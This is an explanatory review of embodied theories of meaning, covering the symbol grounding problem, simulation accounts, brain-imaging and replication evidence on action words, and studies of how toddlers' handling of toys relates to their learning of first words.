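# Embodiment and the grounding of concrete and abstract concepts in language acquisition

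## What does it mean to ground a word?

According to embodied theories of language, words get their meaning from the body's perception, action and feeling. This seems natural for a word such as "cup", which a child hears repeatedly while drinking from a cup, but less so for "justice", which nobody can hold or point at. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have looked for evidence in adults, in infants, in children who were born blind or deaf or who cannot move normally, and recently in artificial systems, but they still disagree about how widely the idea applies.

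*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, gives the standard statement of the problem these theories try to solve. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings to look up, without ever learning what any of them means. This would be very hard for a learner who already speaks another language, but perhaps not impossible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought that a learner with no first language could not learn Chinese from the dictionary alone.

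Harnad was criticizing the theory, then dominant in cognitive science, that the mind is a symbol system, which is a set of tokens with explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. Arithmetic on paper is such a system. The numeral "2" does not look like two of anything, yet a desk calculator still adds correctly. Harnad (2003) pointed out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia entry that reuses the earlier title, that the numerals in a running calculator are as meaningless as numerals on a page. The person who reads the display supplies the meaning. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to an outside reader, if every symbol leads only to other symbols.

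Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad did not deny this, but he objected that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem, since the system would have to distinguish horses, or debts, from everything else it encounters.

Harnad's argument grew out of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for shuffling characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, and that he was arguing against neural networks as well as rule-based programs. Harnad targeted only rule-based programs and believed the grounding problem could be solved. The later sections on artificial systems discuss whether the problem arises again for machines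 that learn from text.

Not every word needs its own link to the world. Suppose a child can recognise horses and stripes. If someone tells the child that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the child can in principle identify a zebra on first sight. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from the words in its description. Learning a new word through words that are already grounded is called indirect grounding, and much of the argument about abstract words concerns how far it can extend. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies the same idea to dictionaries. A reader who already knows enough of the defining words can learn new words from their definitions without going in circles. Some starting vocabulary is therefore necessary, and the open question is how large it must be.

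### Words, concepts and referents

A word is a form that people speak, sign or write. A concept is the knowledge a person uses to recognise and reason about a kind of thing, event or state. The referent is whatever the word picks out in the world. For "cup", the word is a short string of sounds, the concept includes the knowledge that cups hold drinks and may break, and the referents are actual cups.

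A word, the concept it expresses and its referent are distinct. An infant may recognise a cup and expect a drink from it before knowing any word for it. A French speaker uses a different word for much the same concept. Two expressions can also share a referent without sharing a meaning. In Harnad's example, "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" referred to the same man in 2003, but a person could have understood one without ever having heard the other. People plainly have a concept of justice, but it is hard to say what they would point to as the word's referent.

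Grounding here means connecting a word or symbol to something other than more words or symbols. Embodiment is narrower because it requires the connection to run through a body that senses and acts. The dictionary case supports only the need for grounding, since it shows that definitions must stop somewhere but not where. Harnad went further. He considered a symbol system grounded when it can pick out what its symbols refer to without help from an interpreter, and he thought this requires the capacity to sense things and act on them.

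That step is open to dispute. A program trained on labelled photographs links the word "cup" to something other than words, but it has no body with which to hold a cup or feel thirst. Its word "cup" has some grounding on the wide definition, but lacks most of what matters on a strict embodied view. Harnad also did not think that grounding would guarantee meaning. He allowed that a robot might identify and handle everything its words refer to and still have no conscious experience, and he doubted that such a robot would mean anything by its words.

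### Three claims about the body

According to the embodiment thesis, word meanings rest on the body's perception, action and feeling. "Rest on" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The verb "kick" can illustrate how they differ.

The facilitation claim is that bodily experience makes a word easier or quicker to learn. A toddler who has kicked many balls would then need to hear "kick" fewer times than a toddler who has not. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers give one group of children practice at an action, give another group the same amount of talk without the practice, and compare how quickly both learn the word. If the two groups learned equally fast, that would count against the claim, at least for that word and that kind of practice. A correlation between handling things and knowing their names is weaker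 evidence, since parents may also talk more about the things their children handle.

The necessity claim is that a person cannot learn a word's meaning without the relevant bodily experience. How to test it depends on what counts as relevant. If the relevant experience of kicking is moving one's own leg, the claim implies that a child who has never been able to do so cannot learn what "kick" means. If watching other people kick is enough, the same child has had plenty of relevant experience and is no test of the claim. The natural evidence comes from people who have lacked a sense or an ability since birth. One person who has clearly learned the meaning without the experience refutes the claim for that word and that experience. Researchers then tend to disagree about what counts as having learned it. Using "kick" in a sensible sentence is an easier test than telling a kick from a stamp, or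 knowing what a kick does to a door and to a bare foot. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a child who cannot walk may also miss the games and conversations in which other children hear the word.

According to the constitution claim, re-enacting bodily experience is part of understanding a word. When a listener hears "kick", the brain systems that control the leg would partly re-enact a kick, and this re-enactment would be part of the understanding. Psychologists call this process simulation, which the next section explains. Activity in those systems is not enough to establish the claim, because it might come after the listener has understood, much as a mouth may water at the mention of a lemon. A better test is to interfere with the systems. If disturbing control of the leg made people worse at understanding "kick" but not "throw", the case for constitution would be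 much stronger. If patients who had lost that control understood "kick" exactly as well as before, that would count against it.

Facilitation can be true while necessity and constitution are false. Picture books help children learn "elephant", but nobody concludes that the page is part of the word's meaning. Necessity can hold without constitution if a child needs the experience to form the concept but then retains the knowledge in a form that involves no re-enactment. Whether constitution can hold without necessity is less clear. If understanding "kick" consists partly in re-enacting one's own kicks, it seems that someone who has never kicked cannot understand the word. A defender of constitution can reply that this person re-enacts something else, perhaps the sight of other people kicking, and so has a somewhat different concept behind the same word. This reply is reasonable, but it implies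 a difference between the two people's concepts that researchers would need to find.

Artificial systems are mainly relevant to whether a body is necessary for learning what words mean. A machine that learned the meaning of "kick" without a body would show that it is not, but people disagree about whether any machine has done this. Even then, it would be little evidence of how children learn, since a machine may learn the same meaning in a different way.

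### How researchers measure words

To test any of these claims, researchers need to know how abstract a word is, how closely people connect it with the body, and how early children learn it. Most of the data are adults' judgements or parents' reports. Fewer come from tests of children, which also have problems.

Concreteness ratings are the most widely used. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, collected them in early 2013 from more than 4,000 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters scored each word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and most words received at least 25 ratings. The instructions explained the scale by how a word can be taught. One can point to a couch or demonstrate a jump, but has to use other words to explain "justice". "Sailing" scored 4.17 and "religion" 1.71.

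The instructions also defined an abstract word as one whose meaning depends on language. A later finding that low-rated words depend heavily on language may therefore partly reflect the definition the raters were given.

A second weakness is that raters relied mostly on sight and touch, although Brysbaert and colleagues asked them to consider all the senses and their own actions. "Deafening" scored 1.41, close to the abstract end, even though it describes a sound. "Loving" scored 1.73, far below "sailing", although surely more people have experienced love than sailing. The new ratings also correlated strongly with older ones gathered under narrower instructions (0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which suggests that the added wording changed little. And because raters see each word alone, a score may mix several meanings. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues, in *How polysemy affects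 concreteness ratings*, single out metaphorical words as a particular risk, since these typically describe something abstract in terms of something more concrete.

Sensorimotor norms address part of this by asking about each sense and each part of the body separately. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) had people rate 39,707 words from 0 to 5 on eleven dimensions. Six are senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensing the inside of one's own body, as in hunger). The other five are parts of the body used for action: the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. "Rainbow" scores 4.68 for sight and zero for every other sense. "Blink" scores 4.75 for action with the head and zero for the other body parts.

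Raters seem to find detailed questions harder. Nine in ten of the people who rated concreteness said they knew "languidly" well enough to score it, but when Lynott and colleagues asked about the separate senses, only 16 of 35 said so. The norms also record how adults say they experience a thing, not how anyone learned the word or whether the brain re-enacts a blink when a person hears "blink", so a high score cannot by itself support the constitution claim. A sighted adult's score for "rainbow" also cannot show what a blind child knows about rainbows.

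Age of acquisition is the age at which people typically learn a word, and estimates of it depend a good deal on the method. Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert (2012), in *Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words*, asked adults to estimate when they had learned each word. Brysbaert and Biemiller, in *Test-based Age-of-Acquisition norms for 44 thousand English word meanings*, instead used multiple-choice tests that American schoolchildren took between about 1950 and 1980. About 200 children were tested on each meaning, and its score is the school grade at which roughly half of them, or slightly more, knew it.

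The methods in their file can give very different ages for the same word. For "bath", the age is 17 months in parents' reports, about 23 months in a study in which children named pictures, and three and a half years in adult ratings. The school tests place it at grade 2, around age eight, but that is the lowest value on their scale. The tests have the clear advantage of treating meanings separately. Adults gave "bat" a single age of 4.7 years, whereas the tests place the ball-player's stick at grade 2, the flying animal at grade 4, and the old slang sense of a wild good time at the top of the scale.

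Adults' age-of-acquisition ratings are least reliable for early words. Smolík and Filip (2022), in *Corpus-based age of word acquisition*, compared several measures with recordings of twelve English-speaking children, none much older than two years and eight months. Of the 334 words that all twelve children used, adults had rated 75 as learned at age five or later, including "away", "back", "hole" and "shop". Adults hardly remember learning such words, and Smolík and Filip suspect that they instead judge by how easy a word feels, so that long, rare or abstract words seem to be learned later. This is a problem for research on abstract words, because the rated age may partly measure how abstract a word is.

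For the first years of life, researchers therefore rely on the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist that parents fill in. On the form for children aged 8 to 18 months, parents mark whether the child understands a word such as "ball", or both understands and says it. On the form for 16 to 30 months, they mark the words the child says. Parents only have to recognise words on a list, which is easier than recalling them. According to *Parent report of early child language*, Michael Frank's team at Stanford University has pooled more than 80,000 completed forms in 38 languages in a database called Wordbank.

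Researchers can learn little about abstract words like "justice" from a list of several hundred early words. Parents can also overestimate what their children know, especially which words they understand. A child who fetches a rolling ball when a parent says "get the ball" may know the word, or may just want the ball. Spoken words are easier to observe, but the form records only that a child uses a word, not what concept the child has. If the parent of a blind toddler ticks "look", researchers still have to find out what the child means by it.

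## Why might perceiving and acting be part of what a word means?

The constitution claim is the boldest of the three claims about the body. It holds that an adult who hears the word "cup" partly repeats the seeing and handling of cups. This is less obvious than the idea that a child who handles cups learns the word sooner, which most people would accept. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made the best-known case for the constitution claim in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), arguing that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive and act.

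Barsalou argued against amodal symbols, which belong to no particular sense and resemble what they stand for no more than the word "cup" resembles a cup. He proposed perceptual symbols instead, which are records in the systems that did the perceiving, so the brain areas that respond to a red cup also help to represent red when no cup is present. According to Barsalou, nearly every theorist from Aristotle to the early twentieth century held a similar view. It disappeared when behaviourists excluded mental states from psychology. When psychologists began studying mental states again in the middle of the century, they modelled the mind on logic, statistics and programming languages.

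### From handling a cup to understanding "cup"

Barsalou's example is a car, but the steps are the same for a cup. Suppose a child looks at a cup and picks it up. Neurons in visual areas respond to its shape and colour, and neurons in touch and motor areas respond to the handle and the grip. The child attends to only part of this, perhaps the round rim or the fingers closing on the handle, and people tend to store what they attend to. The stored trace is a record of activity in a small subset of these neurons, not a picture, and the child need not be conscious of it.

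Barsalou argued that a record of perception can leave out details. This answers an old objection to treating concepts as mental pictures. A picture of a tiger must show a definite number of stripes, but a person can think of a tiger without thinking of any number. Barsalou said that some neurons respond to stripes without registering how many there are, so a record of their activity would not specify the number either. A trace of a cup's roundness could likewise leave out its size and colour.

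Traces can come from any of the senses, from the position and movement of the body, and from inner states such as emotions or the act of comparing two things. The child's traces of cups may therefore include thirst and the pleasure of drinking. Barsalou relied especially on inner states to explain abstract concepts.

Next, the child sees the cup from the side and from above and links the traces by place, with the handle at the side and the opening at the top. Other links follow the order of events, such as tilting the cup and then tasting the drink. A second cup reminds the child of the first and draws attention to the same parts, so the child stores the new handle at the same place in the structure as the old one. Frequently used links grow stronger, while competing details, such as a thick and a thin handle, inhibit each other. Barsalou called this structure a frame. The frame and the simulations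 it can produce make up a simulator, and in his theory the simulator for cups is the concept of a cup.

The child perceives the sound "cup" too, so it also leaves traces and acquires its own simulator, which becomes linked to the one for cups. Later the sound alone can set off a simulation, a partial and often inaccurate re-enactment in the visual, touch and motor areas. Different contexts would bring back different parts. A sentence about washing up might revive the feel of a wet handle, and one about a high shelf only the look of the cup. Other words attach to parts of a frame, as "trunk" does in the frame for cars.

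Barsalou knew that critics would compare simulators to recordings. A photograph of a cup registers light but does not classify anything, and it cannot combine with a photograph of snow to make a cup of snow. He therefore tried to show that simulators can function as a conceptual system. A new object counts as a cup if the cup simulator can produce a good enough match. Simulators also support inferences. Someone who wants to hide from a person entering a restaurant can simulate that a newspaper would cover their face but a matchbook would not. Simulators can also combine, within limits. People can easily imagine a chair running, because it has legs, but struggle to imagine a watermelon running.

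This shows how a perceptual theory could work, which many psychologists had thought impossible, but it is not yet evidence that the brain works this way. Barsalou said his main support was theoretical. He also left open why attention selects some features over others and how the brain computes the fit between a simulation and an object, which determines whether the object counts as a cup.

### Words and actions that occur together

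The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller reached a similar view in the same year by asking how neurons learn. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's principle that neurons which are often active together become more strongly connected. Caregivers often name an action while a child performs it. If a parent says "kick" whenever a child kicks a ball, the neurons for the word's sound and for the leg movement are repeatedly active together. In time they form one circuit across language and motor areas, and activity in one part spreads to the rest. Words for visible objects would become linked to visual areas in the same way.

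The theory predicts that words for leg actions should involve the brain's leg area and words for arm actions its arm area. But learning by co-occurrence would connect "kick" to the leg area even if the word's meaning lay somewhere else. In *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, Pulvermüller (2005) asked separately whether action words activate the motor system specifically, rapidly and automatically, and whether understanding them relies on that activity.

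The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese extended the action-based approach to cover language learning. Infants hand objects to their parents and take them back before they can say "give". *Developing embodied cognition* (Wellsby and Pexman, 2014) summarises the action-based account, in which these exchanges supply the verb's meaning and the infant attaches the word to actions they already know. The actions first help the child learn the verb and then remain part of what it means, according to this account.

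### The argument and where it can be resisted

The case for constitution can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A word means something to a person only if it connects, directly or through other words, to something other than words.
2. People first connect with things, actions and states by perceiving, acting and feeling.
3. The brain keeps what it learns in this way in a form that depends on the systems for perceiving, acting and feeling.
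4. Understanding a word means using this knowledge, and using it means partly reactivating those systems.
5. Therefore, understanding a word consists partly in re-enacting bodily experience.

The first premise is Harnad's point about the dictionary, and few people would deny the second for words such as "cup". The dispute is mainly about the last two premises. According to Casasanto (2022), in *Embodied Semantics*, both sides accept that information enters through brain areas specialised for one sense or for movement, and that other areas then combine it and store it for the long term. On the embodied view, the combining areas have to reactivate the specialised ones when a person needs the knowledge again, whereas on the traditional view the person can use the knowledge where it is stored.

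A critic can accept that every word needs a link to the world and still deny that people re-enact that link each time they use the word. A thermometer maker may set the scale by putting the instrument in melting ice and then in boiling water. The marks get their meaning from that procedure, but nobody has to repeat it to read the temperature. Similarly, a child might need to see and handle cups to form the concept, but not to use it afterwards. Wellsby and Pexman describe a position of this kind as weak embodiment, in which bodily experience is a source of the concept but people don't have to reactivate that experience when they think.

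Barsalou argued that if an amodal symbol for dogs has to call up perceptual memories of dogs before anyone can understand it, the memories provide the meaning and the symbol is redundant. He also argued that nobody had explained how the brain turns perception into amodal symbols or found direct evidence that it does. And he objected that amodal theories can be made to fit any result after the fact.

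The redundancy argument assumes that the symbol has to call up the memories each time, which is the point in dispute. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger and is still a problem for anyone who believes in amodal concepts. The complaint about flexibility applies to both sides, because if simulations are partial, unconscious and different in every context, it is hard to say which experimental result would show that none took place.

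### Action words and the motor cortex

Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004) tested Pulvermüller's prediction in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. The motor cortex suits this test because separate patches control the face, arm and leg.

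Fourteen right-handed English speakers silently read single words in a brain scanner. The words included fifty for actions of the face, such as "lick", fifty for actions of the arm, such as "pick", and fifty for actions of the leg, such as "kick". The researchers matched the three groups for length, frequency and how easily people can picture the meaning, and did not tell the participants what the experiment was about. In separate scans, the participants moved a foot, an index finger or the tongue so that the researchers could locate each person's motor areas.

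Brain activity for leg words partly overlapped with activity for foot movements, and activity for arm words overlapped with activity for finger movements. Face words activated an area close to the one for tongue movements, but the two areas did not overlap. Hauk and colleagues suggested that this was because words such as "bite" and "chew" involve the jaw or the whole head more than the tongue, and ratings from eight other people supported this explanation.

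The sample was small. In one analysis, the researchers chose patches of the brain that responded to one of the three groups of words, then used the same scans to compare all three groups in those patches, which makes a difference easier to find. But Casasanto reports that several later studies replicated and extended the result, and that others found similar effects beyond movement. Colour words activated areas for seeing colour, and words for fragrant things activated areas for smell. It is fairly safe to conclude that reading an action word often involves the motor system, but what the motor system contributes is a separate question.

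### The action-sentence compatibility effect

A 2002 experiment seemed to show that simulation affects behaviour. Glenberg and his fellow psychologist Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as Art handing you a pen, and others described movement away, such as you handing the pen to Art. Participants held down a central button and answered by moving their hand to another button, either nearer to the body or farther from it. If people understand the first kind of sentence partly by simulating a movement towards themselves, they should be quicker to make a real movement in that direction.

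People respond faster to a sentence when the movement they make to answer matches the direction of the action it describes. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the difference was 155 milliseconds on responses that took 1,766 milliseconds on average. In a second experiment it was 170 milliseconds. Both differences are about 9%, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The finding became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, and researchers often cited it in support of embodied theories. Several later studies replicated or extended it, but eight of nine experiments by the psychologist Megan Papesh failed to produce it.

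Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), including Glenberg, then ran a much larger test, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people, of whom 1,278 remained after the planned exclusions. Before collecting data, the researchers published their method and planned analysis, and said they would consider an effect below 50 milliseconds too small to be of interest.

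No laboratory found a reliable effect. In the twelve laboratories that tested native English speakers, participants took about 1,935 milliseconds to begin their response whether or not the directions matched. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of about half a percent either way. Results from the six laboratories with non-native speakers were similar, although the researchers had to discard many more sentences because of errors.

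Morey and colleagues did not repeat the 2002 procedure exactly. Participants heard the sentences instead of reading them, and a coloured square showed which button meant "yes", as in a 2006 version of the task. The researchers concluded that their result weakens the case for simulation from experiments like this one, but has no clear bearing on brain imaging or on behavioural experiments that use quite different methods. This seems fair, but the original finding had suggested that simulation was strong enough to speed or slow the next hand movement, and there is now little reason to believe that it is.

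Even a reliable effect might not have been strong evidence of simulation. Casasanto argues that most behavioural experiments cannot test for simulation because theories without it predict the same results. For example, people were quicker to decide that two words were related when the words were arranged on the screen like the objects they name, as when "cup" appeared above "saucer". Participants may have simulated a cup on a saucer, or they may just have known that cups go on top and been slowed down by a display that conflicted with this knowledge.

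### Brain activity in children

Adults have had decades to connect words with actions, so studies of children are needed to show how the connections begin. Few brain studies have examined children's word meanings, and their samples tend to be small, partly because young children find it hard to keep still.

The most useful experiments compare two ways of learning the same kind of word. Wellsby and Pexman review studies in which children aged five to seven learned made-up verbs. The children performed the action and said the word aloud for some verbs, and watched an experimenter do both for others. When they then heard the verbs during fMRI, motor areas, including areas associated with grasping, became active only for the verbs they had learned by acting.

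This supports the idea that words become linked to the movements that accompany them. It is better evidence than a scan of adults reading "kick", because the researchers controlled how the children learned. However, the children said a verb aloud only when they also performed the action, so they may have paid more attention to those verbs or remembered them better, although it is hard to see why this alone would affect brain areas for grasping. The scans also do not show whether the motor activity helped the children understand the verbs. The children had learned other verbs by watching, apparently without the same motor activity. If they understood both sets equally well, that would be evidence against a strong constitution claim, at least one about the child's own movements.

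In *Neural correlates of visualizations of concrete and abstract words in preschool children*, D'Angiulli, Griffiths and Marmolejo-Ramos (2015) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while preschoolers heard a word and then chose the matching picture from four. Concrete words produced most of the activity in the first 300 milliseconds, and activity for abstract words became evident only after that. They concluded that children visualise both kinds of word, but in ways that differ in complexity.

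That conclusion goes well beyond the recordings. The abstract words were also harder, and the researchers counted difficulty as part of abstractness, so the delay may only mean that the children needed more time. Scalp electrodes are also poor at locating brain activity. And a task in which every answer is a picture encourages children to think of pictures, whether or not they normally do so when they hear the word.

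### Is the activity part of the meaning?

In 2008, the cognitive neuroscientists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed another explanation for the brain evidence. Someone who hears "kick" may first retrieve an abstract concept of kicking, without any re-enactment. Because this concept is connected to the systems that control kicking, activity then spreads to the leg area. The leg area would become active whenever the person understood the word, but only as a by-product of understanding it. Wellsby and Pexman call this secondary embodiment. Caramazza and colleagues (2014) noted that researchers still disagreed about whether the findings support embodiment or fit classical theories equally well.

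The objection is strong because it explains the pattern that Hauk and colleagues found. If the concept of kicking is connected to the leg area and the concept of picking to the arm area, activity will spread from each concept to the matching area. The objection also fits the children's scans, since acting out a verb would create a connection that watching does not. Scans can count against the older view that motor areas have nothing to do with word meaning, but they cannot easily distinguish simulation from spreading activity.

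One embodied answer is based on timing. According to Casasanto, people can tell whether a word makes sense in its context within about 400 milliseconds, so simulation must happen faster than that to contribute to understanding. fMRI is too slow to test this, because blood flow may peak four or five seconds after the neural event. Pulvermüller's group therefore used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. They found activity in the matching motor areas within tens of milliseconds of when listeners could identify the word. This makes it unlikely that people first understand the word and then deliberately imagine the action. But activity can also spread between connected areas that quickly, so the timing fits Mahon and Caramazza's account as well.

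A second answer is that there may be no separate concept for the activity to spread from. In Pulvermüller's theory, the word form and the action belong to one circuit, and Hauk and colleagues suggested that the circuit's motor part may be critical for processing the word. Someone who believes in an abstract concept of kicking then has to say what it contains. They could plausibly say it contains what one's own kicks, other people's kicks and a horse's kicks have in common, which no single motor program could supply. Many current models include both an abstract concept and a motor contribution. *Dynamics of language grounding* describes models in which one kind of brain system takes part in understanding any word, while another varies with the experiences the word evokes. On such models, the disagreement is partly about how much each system contributes.

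To test whether the motor system contributes to understanding words, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether understanding changes. Casasanto describes an experiment by Roel Willems and colleagues (2011) that used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic coil on the scalp alters activity in the brain area beneath it. They stimulated the area for planning hand movements on the left or right side of right-handed people's brains. The participants then decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real verbs. Stimulation on the left, the side that controls the right hand, changed how quickly people responded to verbs such as "write" but not to verbs such as "wander". Stimulation on the right affected neither.

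This is the best kind of evidence so far for the constitution claim, because the effect was specific to the hand that people write with. It is still indirect, since a person can recognise "write" as a real verb without thinking much about writing. Someone who holds that concepts are abstract can also suppose that activity flows back from the motor area to the concept, so that disturbing the motor area has a slight effect on the concept. Casasanto, who is sympathetic to simulation, acknowledges that the known effects on speed and accuracy are small, and finds little evidence that interference substantially influences how people construct meaning.

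A more decisive experiment would test what people understand as well as how fast they respond. Suppose disturbing the leg area made people confuse "kick" with "stamp" but left them able to distinguish "punch" from "slap", and disturbing the arm area did the reverse. That result would be hard to explain if motor activity were only a by-product of understanding. Lasting motor impairments provide a natural version of this test.

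Recent studies have moved towards finer measurements. Shibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity*, had people grip with high or low force in the scanner and judge how intense the actions in sentences were. They then looked for patterns of brain activity common to both tasks. A common pattern would be stronger evidence than activity in the expected region, because it would match a particular feature of the action, but it would still be a correlation. The left intraparietal sulcus also lies outside the motor cortex and helps people deal with quantities in general, so a common pattern there might represent "a lot" and "a little" rather than anything specific to gripping. *A Novel Approach to Map the Causal Impact of Brain Stimulation* describes a way to combine stimulation with language models, on the premise that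 broad contrasts such as concrete and abstract miss much of what distinguishes one word from another.

*Theory of Mind and the brain substrates* cites a study that compared patients with damage to sensorimotor areas, patients with brain damage elsewhere and healthy people. Its results indicated that sensorimotor areas have a crucial role in understanding what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as making a promise. This is causal evidence of a sort that scans of healthy people cannot provide, but it concerns a different ability from knowing what a word means. For example, a listener can know what "kick" means and still fail to notice that someone has promised to kick something.

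## How do infants use their bodies to learn their first words?

A parent says "train" while a toy train, a car, a ball and a cup lie on the floor. A child who knows none of these names cannot tell from the sound alone which toy the parent means, or whether the parent means a toy at all. Psychologists call this referential uncertainty and usually trace it to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Most proposed solutions involve some mental skill in the child. Children may work out what the speaker has in mind, assume that a new word names a whole object, or keep track of what is present on the many occasions when people say "train".

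Laboratory experiments show that infants have skills for working out which object a word names. But Chen Yu and Linda Smith, then both psychologists at Indiana University, suspected that this problem is smaller for a toddler than it looks to an adult. A toddler picks up one toy and holds it close to the face, where it looks large and hides the others. If the parent names the toy at that moment, the child has little left to work out.

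### What a child sees while holding a toy

In *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, Yu and Smith (2012) tested this with small cameras worn low on the forehead. Six toddlers, about 18 months old, each sat at a table with a parent and played with three unfamiliar toys at a time, from a set of nine. The parents had a list of made-up names to use, but did not know that the researchers would test the children afterwards.

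Software measured how much of each video frame each toy filled. A toy counted as dominant if it took up at least 5% of the image and more than half of the area covered by all the toys. One toy was dominant in almost 40% of the frames from the toddlers' cameras, but only 5% of those from the parents' cameras. The toddler was holding the dominant toy 52% of the time and the parent 20% of the time. Otherwise, it was lying on the table near the child.

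After the play session, an experimenter showed the child three toys, asked for one by name and recorded where the child looked. The experimenter tested each name twice, and the researchers counted it as learned if the child looked at the correct toy both times. The toddlers learned an average of 5.5 of the nine names, compared with about one expected from guessing.

When a parent said a name that the child went on to learn, the named toy filled 6.3% of the child's view on average, compared with about 4% for names the child did not learn. It had already looked larger than the other toys for about three seconds before the parent spoke. For learned names, children were also more likely to be holding the named toy than another one from four seconds before the parent spoke until five seconds after. For names they did not learn, this lasted only from 2.5 seconds before until 1.2 seconds after.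 Repetition did not help, as parents said the learned names 4.5 times on average and the others 6.5 times. This may be because they kept naming toys that the child was ignoring.

Six pairs is a small sample, although the difference in size appeared in every pair. Pereira, Smith and Yu (2013), in *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning*, found a similar pattern with the same kind of camera. Neither study tracked the children's eyes, but this is probably a minor problem because toddlers tend to turn their heads and eyes together. According to *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, about 80% of young children's gaze in such settings falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera image. A more serious worry is that three toys on a white table are much easier to tell apart than the contents of an ordinary living room.

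### Eye tracking in a messier room

Yu's laboratory later used eye trackers that infants can wear while moving around. In *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let 36 infants, about 19 months old on average, play with a parent among 24 toys on the floor. The parents named toys 1,508 times without prompting. The researchers examined where the infant looked in the three seconds after each naming began.

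In about 65% of cases, the infant looked at the right toy for the whole three seconds or did not look at it at all. These two outcomes were about equally common, and an infant who missed the right toy usually looked mostly at a single wrong one. The infants seldom divided their attention among many candidates, although the classic description of the problem assumes that they do. They were just as likely to concentrate on one toy when the parent was silent or talking about something else, so hearing a name did not cause this focus. Such a child has less trouble choosing among toys, but has to avoid learning from the many times the parent names one toy while the child is absorbed in another.

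In *Embodied attention resolves visual ambiguity to support infants' real-time word learning*, Schroer and Yu (2023) recorded 29 infants aged 12 to 26 months playing with ten unfamiliar toys in a home-like room, to find out which instances of naming a toy lead to learning. They examined roughly seven seconds around each naming. In 17% of cases only the named toy dominated the infant's view, and in 8% a single wrong toy did. In 66%, at least two toys dominated at different moments, which Schroer and Yu classed as ambiguous.

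The size of the named toy did not predict learning this time, but what the infant was holding did, mainly in the ambiguous cases. In these cases, infants held the named toy 54% of the time when they went on to learn its name and 35% when they did not. They held other toys 43% of the time when they learned the name and 72% when they did not. They also looked longer at the toys whose names they learned. *Looking is not enough*, an earlier analysis of the same play sessions, found that looking alone did not predict learning, but looking at a toy while handling it did.

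The learning test was weak, however. Infants saw two toys on a screen and heard one name, and each name was tested twice. Schroer and Yu counted a name as learned if the infant looked more at the right toy both times, counted it as not learned if the infant was wrong both times, and dropped the rest. An infant who was only guessing would get both tests right as often as both wrong. The infants got both right for 66 names and both wrong for 56, so many of the "learned" names were probably lucky guesses. Lucky guesses would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so they are no reason to dismiss the result for holding, but they make it hard to conclude that the size of the toy is unimportant.

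Yu's laboratory, now at the University of Texas at Austin, has since studied other everyday activities. *How Children Learn from Everyday Life*, a summary by Pupil Labs, which makes the eye trackers, describes two of the laboratory's papers from 2026. In one, infants at play seldom looked at their parents' faces and instead followed their parents' hands to find the relevant toy. In the other, infants aged 12 to 25 months watched their parents prepare food, and watched longest when an action had a visible result, such as spreading jelly. Infants can therefore also learn something from what other people do with their hands.

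The laboratory has also studied picture books. *Baby Geniuses*, a university magazine profile of Yu (Oppenheimer, 2026), reports that toddlers' own pointing did more than their parents' pointing to focus attention and clarify what a word meant. The children learned words more efficiently when they took the lead.

### The hand or the interest?

A rival explanation for all this is that interest leads a child both to pick up an object and to learn its name. Holding a toy might then be only a sign that the child is ready to learn its name, not a cause of the learning.

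Yu and Smith acknowledged that their data could not rule out that interest explains both the holding and the learning, since they had only observed what the children chose to do. They replied that interest may help children learn by leading them to pick up the toy. Holding it removes clutter from the view and keeps the child's attention in one place, which makes the child more interested. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that clutter should make a name harder to learn even when the toy is interesting. The later failure to find an effect of size is a problem for it. If a large, isolated image is not what connects holding with learning, then either the hand helps in some other way or holding is mostly a sign of interest.

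Holding an object may simply make a child attend to it for longer. *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction* describes a similar hypothesis, that when parents and infants attend to the same object, vocabulary grows because the infant stays with the object longer. Holding would then be one of several ways to prolong attention. In *Leader–follower dynamics during early social interactions matter for infant word learning*, Goupil, Dautriche and colleagues (2024) give holding even less of a role and hypothesize that an infant's decision to look at an object already signals an internally driven rise in attention.

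Infants do not always handle an object when a caregiver names it. *Sitting and caregiver speech input in typically developing infants*, which also included infants with cerebral palsy, found that infants were looking at the named object in 75% of cases but touching it in only 39%. The caregiver was touching it in 74%.

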